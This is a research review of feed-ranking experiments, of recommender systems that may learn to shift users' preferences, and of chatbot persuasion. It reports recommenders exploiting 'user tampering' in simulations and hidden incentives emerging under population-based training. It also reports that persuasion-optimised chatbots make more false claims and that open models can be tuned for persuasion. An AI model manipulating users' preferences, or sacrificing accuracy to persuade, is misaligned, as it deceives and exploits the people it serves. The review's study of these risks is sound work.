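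Switching feed ranking on did not change party identification or affective polarization, and the estimated effect on affective polarization was almost exactly zero. The shift in policy views seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. About 22% of the people who completed the first survey did not complete the last. Dropout was similar on the two assigned feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues calculated that it does not explain the results.

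Browser data from some participants suggest how the algorithm affected people. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, which changed their chronological feeds even though they were not using them. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5).

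### What an experiment in switching off can miss

A feed algorithm can affect people's political views even if switching it off changes nobody's. On X, switching the algorithm on changed users' views, but switching it off during the same weeks did not change the views of other users.

One possible explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithmic feed. Suppose Dana's algorithmic feed shows her posts by three anti-tax activists, and she follows them. If she then switches to the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts she follows, she will still see the activists' posts. An experiment that begins that day would compare her with someone who stayed on the algorithmic feed, and might find no difference because both still read the activists. Experiments that switch the algorithm off therefore measure only the part of its effect that wears off during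 the study.

Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook, and so also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers set in advance.

Another weakness of the argument is that a chronological feed is also a particular mixture of content. In the Meta experiment, it showed users more untrustworthy material and, on Facebook, less incivility. If these changes push attitudes in opposite directions, their combined effect can be close to zero even though each of them matters. The findings also depend on which outcomes are measured. A study of X that had measured only party identification and affective polarization would have found no effect in either direction.

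But none of this proves that Facebook's algorithm had a large hidden effect before 2020. Even on X, the explanation is incomplete, because some participants switched the algorithm on and others switched it off, but nobody did both. Those who had originally chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry between switching on and switching off, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may contribute to it.

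The null results suggest that offering people a chronological feed, or the feed without profiling that EU law requires very large platforms to provide, is unlikely to reverse within a few months any effect earlier ranking had on their opinions.

### Filter bubbles

The filter-bubble hypothesis holds that personalised ranking increasingly shows people what they already agree with. Partisans on X do see mostly their own side, but much of this comes from the accounts they choose to follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm showed Democrats more content from the other side, with conservative posts making up 9.3% of the political content in their algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. Republicans and Independents also saw slightly more conservative content with the algorithm on, 54.2% against 52.4%.

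*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern. X's algorithm amplified right-leaning content for left-leaning users by more than 22% and reduced left-leaning content for right-leaning users by 17%. It therefore favoured right-leaning material for both groups, rather than creating bubbles by favouring each side's own material.

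Other evidence fits the hypothesis better. X's algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from politically mixed sources than its algorithmic feed, which implies that the algorithm had been narrowing what people saw. However, Li and Gao note that a companion experiment that reduced like-minded content on Facebook did not measurably change attitudes.

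The audit also found that X's algorithm increased toxic content by about 80% for left-leaning users, with no significant change for right-leaning ones. If the opposing posts that reach Democrats are disproportionately toxic, seeing a wider range of views could worsen their opinion of Republicans.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hostility directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (final version in *Science*, 2025). They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and had some political content in their feeds. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A political post that expressed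 at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of the feed.

The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds changed only in the last seven days. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in a trial that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 took part in a trial that added more of them. Each trial had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

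Moving hostile posts down raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding them lowered it by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). These changes are small and both intervals come close to zero, but it is reassuring that opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. While people were scrolling, anger and sadness also fell by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts were moved down, and rose by about as much when they were added. These emotional effects were not detectable in the survey after the experiment.

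It is harder to say how the size of the effect depends on the amount of hostility. Exposure fell by 91% in one trial and rose by 23% in the other, yet warmth changed by about the same amount in both. The added posts came from other participants' feeds, so they may have differed from the posts people usually saw. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a considerable difference between the two effects.

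Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X or in rates of liking and reposting. They also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. This suggests that an engagement formula may promote hostility partly by promoting politics in general.

### Bridging-based ranking

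Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X applies the same principle in Community Notes, which attach user-written corrections to posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of bridging-based ranking with 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. It was the largest and longest of these re-ranking experiments.

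One version, called Diverse Approval, uses a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. A post's score is the lower of the two ratings, and only posts that score at least 3 qualify. Suppose an attack on the council rates 5 with one side and 2 with the other, while an explanation of the repairs rates 3 with both. Only the explanation qualifies, although the attack's ratings have the higher total, 7 against 6. The method depends on the model's guesses about both sides, which the researchers did not systematically validate.

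The experiment compared five alternative feeds with the platforms' own ranking. Some changed only the order of posts, and others replaced or added posts.

| Feed | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like | −0.042 |
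| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five feeds, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the group by about one place in a hundred. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The change sounds larger when Stray and colleagues compare it with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarization.

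The result is statistically significant, but Stray and colleagues had registered ten primary outcomes. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 40%. The estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. The experiment found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy between the parties, well-being or knowledge of the news.

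The evidence for bridging itself is weaker than the average suggests. Neither Uprank Bridging nor Diverse Approval had a significant effect on its own. The two feeds with significant effects either pushed hostile posts down or added news. However, the two Uprank Bridging feeds did not differ significantly, so it is too early to conclude that only removing hostility matters.

On average across the five feeds, users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A platform could therefore adopt such a feed without losing much of its users' time, and X might even gain some. But users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both feeds added posts from accounts that users did not follow, and in Challenging Stereotypes these replaced political posts that users might have valued.

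### Effects across whole networks

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they could not show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for all its users.

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. For example, the person who wrote the post about the doubled tax may learn that alarm brings attention and write more alarming posts. Dana may see them in an algorithmic feed, and a neighbour who follows that person may see them in a chronological one. Comparing the two readers in an experiment will not reveal the harm they share. Ranking can therefore have a serious effect on public debate even if its effects on individuals are weak.

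Clementson's commentary does not measure the size of this effect. A study by Gurjar and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, provides some evidence for the mechanism. It found that users who suddenly became popular posted more and made their posts more like those that had brought them attention. Stray and colleagues expect that applying their feeds to everyone would reduce polarization further, partly because authors would adapt their posts, but their experiment could not test this.

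*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated a change of ranking for a whole network. The researchers fitted a model to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, using retweets of politicians and news outlets. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, based on the behaviour of similar users and on how often each outlet or politician posts. The other determines whether the user retweets them. Separating the two allowed the researchers to change the ranking without changing users' habits.

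When every simulated user had a chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more sources, and the audiences of different sources overlapped more. This happened in every simulated month, and engagement fell modestly. Simulated warnings about manipulation techniques and prompts to think about accuracy barely changed the separation between audiences. A ranking designed to raise both engagement and diversity achieved about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains.

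People can retweet a wider range of sources without holding less polarized opinions, so these results are compatible with the null findings at Meta. The model reproduces the separation between audiences only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and real monthly values. It also takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so it leaves out how those authors respond to ranking, which is Clementson's concern.

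### Platforms, periods and devices

Both re-ranking experiments on existing platforms used browser extensions, which do not work in phone apps. The science journalist Simon Makin reports that Piccardi's team is exploring a version for apps, which is technically harder. Stray and colleagues accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, and participants' phone feeds were not re-ranked. This probably made the measured effects smaller than if phone feeds had been re-ranked too. Gauthier and colleagues avoided the problem by using X's own setting, but had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had kept to it. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

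The participants were also unusual in other ways. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to obtain their sample, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way. Gauthier and colleagues studied people who used X at least several times a month, and expect smaller effects among occasional users.

All the experiments on political attitudes took place in the United States, most of them around a presidential election. X is an unusually political platform, and its owner's preferences may affect what it promotes, so the conservative shift may not occur on other platforms. Experiments lasting seven weeks, or even six months, reveal little about the effects of years of exposure, as an outside expert says of the X experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*. Platforms can also change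 their algorithms without telling researchers, even in the middle of a study. X has cut its published weight for replies since 2023, so estimates from the summer of 2023 may not hold for its current feed.

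## Whether recommenders learn to change their users' preferences

The experiments on feeds measured what happened to people's views. They could not show whether ranking systems had learned to cause such changes because the changes paid. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or likes that the system's own outputs cause, and the argument that training will lead recommenders to produce such shifts has four premises:

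1. Training rewards the system for engagement over time, and not only for the next click.
2. The system's choices change what its users like.
3. Some users are easier to engage after the change.
4. Training finds the choices that bring these changes about.

Suppose a platform can show Dana either of two feeds. A varied feed gets 5 clicks every day. A narrow feed, full of arguments about local taxes, gets only 4 clicks on the first day, but it narrows her tastes and gets 7 a day afterwards. A system judged on one day's clicks picks the varied feed. But the narrow feed is ahead after two days, by 11 clicks to 10, and after ten days it has 4 + 9 × 7 = 67 clicks to the varied feed's 50.

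Systems that look ahead often use reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that aims for the highest total reward over a sequence of actions. Designers usually set a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a click tomorrow counts for γ times as much as a click today. Over an unlimited future, the varied feed is then worth 5/(1 − γ) and the narrow one 4 + 7γ/(1 − γ), so the narrow feed is worth more whenever γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9, the totals happen to be 50 and 67 again. At γ = 0, only today's clicks count, and researchers call such a system myopic.

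### Where the argument could fail

Many recommenders optimize only for users' immediate responses. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that the control models in recent trials on search, related images and notifications at the image-sharing site Pinterest predicted only immediate engagement. They explain that reinforcement learning is hard to deploy because it needs a lot of interaction data and has to choose among an enormous number of items.

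People may also be harder to change than the example assumes. An apparently new taste may be an old one the person has only just discovered. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn what they like from what they have consumed, so their learning depends on how varied their past exposure was. In such a model, a narrow feed could keep Dana from finding out that she likes birds without changing any of her tastes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences, and under its assumptions the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly. Both papers use mathematical models, not observations of users. Franklin and colleagues, however, cite psychological research in which preferences follow behaviour, which would allow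 repeated clicking to create a liking.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that changed users might be easier to engage because a platform has more content for some tastes than for others, or because strong preferences produce more engagement than mild ones. However, people with narrow feeds may get bored and leave. Wang and colleagues found that occasional Pinterest users who engaged deeply with content in several categories were more likely to become regular users. This is only a correlation, but if varied interests keep people coming back, a recommender optimising over a long horizon could favour the varied feed. The 7 clicks a day in the example are an assumption.

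Finally, training may miss an opportunity to change users' preferences even when one exists. A user's return next week is a rare, delayed signal that is difficult to attribute to any one recommendation. Most of the technical research concerns this last step, and nearly all of it uses simulated users.

### Tests for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender may change its mix of users, as when inflammatory posts attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, or it may change the interests of the users it already has. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, so a platform that watched only its model's accuracy might think the model had improved. Such shifts can also be good,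 as when a collision alarm changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training, and revealed if it would. Short-sighted training is one way to hide an incentive. They built two very small problems, which they call unit tests, to test whether an apparently harmless change to the training method could reveal it again.

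In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. The most accurate prediction is 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will not vary in the next round. This false prediction adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the loss later. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a higher loss now to reduce its loss later.

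The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always defects gets −½ a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it should defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperation would mean that a supposedly short-sighted agent was acting on long-term rewards.

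Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. Large populations often failed, even though the performance measure had not changed. One cause is that selection acts over a longer period than each learner's own training. Another is correlation, because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and so tends to be collecting the reward for that earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs through correlation alone, with a discount factor of 0 and no population.

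They also simulated a news recommender in which every article shown at the top raised the user's interest in its topic. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among learners with accuracy above 60%, it changed interests more at the same level of accuracy. The simulation guaranteed that users' interests would change, so the result shows only how much population-based training added to that change. A proposed remedy, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits later from the changes it caused, worked well in the unit tests but poorly in the news simulation.

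The result weakens the reply that most rankers optimise only for short-term results. Pinterest tunes the weights of its ranking formula outside the ranking model and judges new versions in weeks-long trials, partly by how many people return. These trials could favour a ranker that happens to change users in profitable ways, even if it predicts only the next click. This selection is probably much weaker than in the simulations, where it went on continually.

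### A definition of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define the problem with an incentive diagram of the kind described earlier. The recommender takes an action A, the state S records how users have responded, and the reward R depends on that record. A separate variable, θ, represents the user's actual interests, which the state doesn't record. The diagram includes θ because users with different interests can have identical records. For example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Alice will probably respond better than Bob to an article on federal politics.

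The intended path to reward is A → S → R. For example, the system recommends something Alice likes and she clicks on it. An unintended path is A → θ → S → R, where the system changes what she likes so that its later recommendations succeed more often. User tampering is "learnable" if the path through θ exists and some change in θ would raise the expected reward. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

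No platform can run that comparison, because it requires users unaffected by recommendations. The definition also covers benign cases. A recommender that introduced Dana to jazz because she would enjoy it for years would count as exploiting user tampering.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five simulated users to see whether tampering would emerge. It made 30 consecutive recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing items from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies an empirical finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

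The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to find out which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed items from the opposite side, and in the second half it mostly showed items from the user's own side. This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing items instead of left-wing ones loses about 8 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 2.4 clicks. If those items pushed the user all the way to the limit, 15 later left-wing items would add 15 × (0.75 − 0.40) = 5.25 clicks. Nothing the recommender showed could change the centrist's preferences.

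A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as much reward. Tampering was therefore not especially rewarding in this simulation, but every repeat of the training arrived at it. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple learning method that provably approaches the best strategy. The deep-learning versions that companies use have no such guarantee, so they might not learn to tamper.

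### Estimating a shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that a company should predict how a new recommender will change people before it launches it. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list x of the same length. The item's value to the user is u·x, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The method has four steps:

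1. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose, so that it estimates each user's next preferences. Since nobody can observe preferences, a formula called a choice model converts the estimate into predicted choices, and training compares these with the real ones.
2. Let the new recommender produce a list of items, simulate the user's choice, add both to the user's history and repeat. This gives a forecast of preferences under a system that no real user has met.
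3. Compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers are willing to trust. The paper uses two baselines, the user's initial preferences u₀ and the preferences uʳ that the user would develop with a random feed.
4. Train the recommender on u·x + ν₁(u₀·x) + ν₂(uʳ·x), where ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the baselines count.

The formula adds terms rather than subtracting a penalty, but the effect is the same. An item scores well only if it would also have appealed to the user as she used to be and as she would have become with a random feed.

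Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table gives the average total value of the items those users chose, measured by three sets of preferences. (The published totals differ from the sums of the rows by up to 0.02.)

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
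| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items it chose had slightly negative value by the users' original preferences. The penalty brought its choices much closer to both baselines and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company might disagree. The large rise in the total is less informative than it looks, because the penalised systems were optimised for that total.

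Those figures come from training on the simulated users' true behaviour, which no company could know. When the recommender trained on the neural network's imitation of the users instead, the penalised version still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36. The network ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that system look much less harmful than it was.

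The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, and the system shifted users toward those preferences. Real people may not be more predictable when they hold particular preferences, or the preferences that make them more predictable may be harmless.

### Why short-sighted training is not enough

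A short-sighted system has no incentive to change Dana, but it may change her anyway. If a technical fault shows her the narrow feed for one day, her tastes narrow, and the next morning that feed would earn 7 clicks while the varied one would still earn 5. A system judged on a single day's clicks then chooses the narrow feed every day. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted recommender moved users' preferences towards the same region as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

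Facebook published a model of this kind of drift in 2021. It assumes that people come to like recommended items slightly more if the items already suit them, and slightly less if they don't. The recommender favours items with high scores and has no long-term goal. Even with mild drift, preferences in the model never settle. A small initial liking for one category leads to more recommendations from it, which strengthen the liking. More randomness in the recommendations slows the process.

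The drift appeared only in mathematics and simulations, some of which used real data sets. However, Facebook ran one experiment on a real video recommender, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for people who kept seeing a lot of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%, which suggests that the recommender had been showing these users more such videos than was good even for the company.

Designers can also remove the incentive without shortening the horizon. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calculates the reward as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under a default action. If the default is the varied feed, the narrow feed is credited only with the 4 clicks a day that Dana would have given it with unchanged preferences. Over ten days, it earns 40 clicks and the varied feed earns 50. *Incentives for Responsiveness,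 Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) similarly proposes rewarding a system for the clicks that the user's original opinions would have produced.

This requires a model of the original user that her later behaviour does not affect. *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that if designers fit the model to past clicks, as is common, its predictions will depend on how people react to recommendations, and the incentive can return. In Dana's case, a model refitted after her tastes had narrowed would again predict 7 clicks a day from the narrow feed. But if the model never changes, Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

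Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no incentive to change preferences may still affect them systematically as a side effect. They consider their approach safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be like a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not through random fumbling. If Facebook's drift model is right, however, unintended influence can change some tastes.

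### No neutral baseline

Any penalty on preference shifts needs a baseline, and choosing one means deciding which changes in a person are acceptable. If the baseline is Dana's initial preferences, the penalty applies to her new interest in birdwatching, even though she welcomes it. A random feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because its content depends on what people upload. If half the posts about the bridge are furious, a random feed will expose her to a lot of fury, and the result will count as natural. Carroll and colleagues introduced the random feed only as a substitute for an ideal they could not observe, a user who could take in all the available content and control how her own preferences developed.

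Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that better data alone would not solve the problem. In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100 by his initial values, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him is the best strategy whenever there are more than two steps. If it uses only his initial values, it will leave him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies at the start, a system following the same rule will keep feeding them to him forever.

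The mathematics cannot determine whether Bob's original or changed preferences should count. The same numbers could describe a reluctant patient whom an assistant coaxes into exercising and who is later glad of it, and many people would then favor the patient's changed preferences. The paper compares eight possible objectives, and all of them either permit influence that seems wrong or are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing.

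*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in any single step and over a given period. These limits still require choosing a baseline from which to measure the change, and the paper accepts that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

Even inferring preferences from behaviour requires a judgment. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both what someone wants and how rational they are. If Dana clicks on every row about the tax, she may enjoy them, or she may be unable to resist posts she would rather not see. Anyone building a choice model has to assume one or the other.

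### How far deployed recommenders look ahead

Pinterest now trains its rankers on more than the next click. Wang and colleagues describe a reward that sums a user's later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same session, giving less weight to those that come later. The ranking formula is still a weighted sum of predictions, but one term now predicts what the user will do after opening an image. On the home feed, this raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, and weekly users by 0.1%. An earlier Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trained a ranker on whether people returned to saved images within a period of up to seven days. In a two-month trial with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by roughly 1 to 1.4%.

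These horizons run from the rest of a session to a week. In the invented example, two days were enough for the narrow feed to score higher, so these horizons are long enough in principle to reward a change in tastes. Neither project reported whether tastes had changed in that way, and gains of around 1% or less do not suggest that the rankers had learned a powerful way to change people's tastes.

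Pinterest also deliberately trains its deployed recommender to broaden what people look at. Its engineers doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike anything in their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. It is unknown whether the change created new interests or uncovered existing ones.

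The same uncertainty affects the most striking field evidence. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a 2022 trial on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For one week, the platform slightly raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Each person in the treatment group received at most one boosted video, and most received none, but late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%. Eight weeks later, it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. The treatment group's feeds also changed. For example, games went from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%.

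The researchers think that the recommender had corrected its estimate of existing tastes. Categories related to celebrity entertainment gained the most space in the feed, which fits this explanation. But people became more likely to watch what they were shown in almost every category, which does not look like a new enthusiasm for celebrities. This is reasonable evidence that the videos did not simply work as advertising, but the trial measured only behaviour, so some tastes may have changed as well. Keeping people awake was not the recommender's objective, since the platform's staff chose the videos and the system learned from the responses.

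Company trials could answer the question better if they followed people's interests for longer and also asked them what they wanted. Pinterest's home-feed trials generally involved 1.5% of traffic for three or four weeks. In one of them, a penalty for images that people closed within a second improved the overall figures at first, but over a longer period less active users engaged less and returned less often. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) adds that a test on part of the audience can give a misleading estimate of a full launch's effect, because the algorithm adapts. The tests that companies normally run could therefore miss a slow shift in preferences across a whole platform.

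## How far chatbots can persuade people

A chatbot can write an argument for a particular user and answer their objections within a second, whereas a feed can influence them only by choosing among posts that other people wrote. To measure how well this works, researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds, then compare their opinions before and after the conversation, or with those of a control group. In most of these experiments, the chatbot argues for one side using facts or claims that appear factual.

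### What makes a conversation persuasive

The largest study of this kind is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. The study covered 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The study measured the effect as the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

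A conversation with the model GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word text by the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |
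| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The effect of size is logarithmic. The fitted line predicts a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. A hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Those versions are thought to be equally large, so the difference probably comes from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Among the commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

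Small groups can post-train models for persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicts how far a reply will move someone. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched the older GPT-4o. Safeguards at the leading companies would not stop anyone from doing this with a downloaded model. However, training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect.

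Personalization added at most 1 point to the models' persuasive effect, much less than its reputation suggests. The models received a participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some conditions also nine details such as age and political party. One possible reason for the small effect is that people state their objections during a conversation anyway, so even a model that knows nothing about someone at the start can soon respond to their concerns. The experiments did not test a chatbot with access to months of a person's private conversations.

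Instructing the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight persuasion strategies tested. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. But the researchers randomized the instructions, not the claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect.

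Facts also don't always make a chatbot more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. With GPT-4.1, the share of people taking the chatbot's side rose by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it. Claude, Gemini and Grok did slightly better with the instruction in that experiment, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

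### Why persuasive models make more false claims

A web-searching model checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The methods that increased persuasion tended to lower this share. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, with nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

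Models seem to produce falsehoods as a by-product of searching for more material, and the falsehoods don't seem to be why people change their minds. Telling one model to invent evidence made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. A developer who rewards a model only for changing minds may unintentionally make it less truthful, a side effect similar to those of engagement ranking.

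Listeners do little to correct this. In the 2026 study of debaters described below, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A conversation full of factual claims looks like rational persuasion even when the listener has no time to check them, as when Dana hears 22 claims about municipal bonds in nine minutes.

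### Against canvassers and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The researchers also found 87 talented amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and hired canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

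| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI's average.

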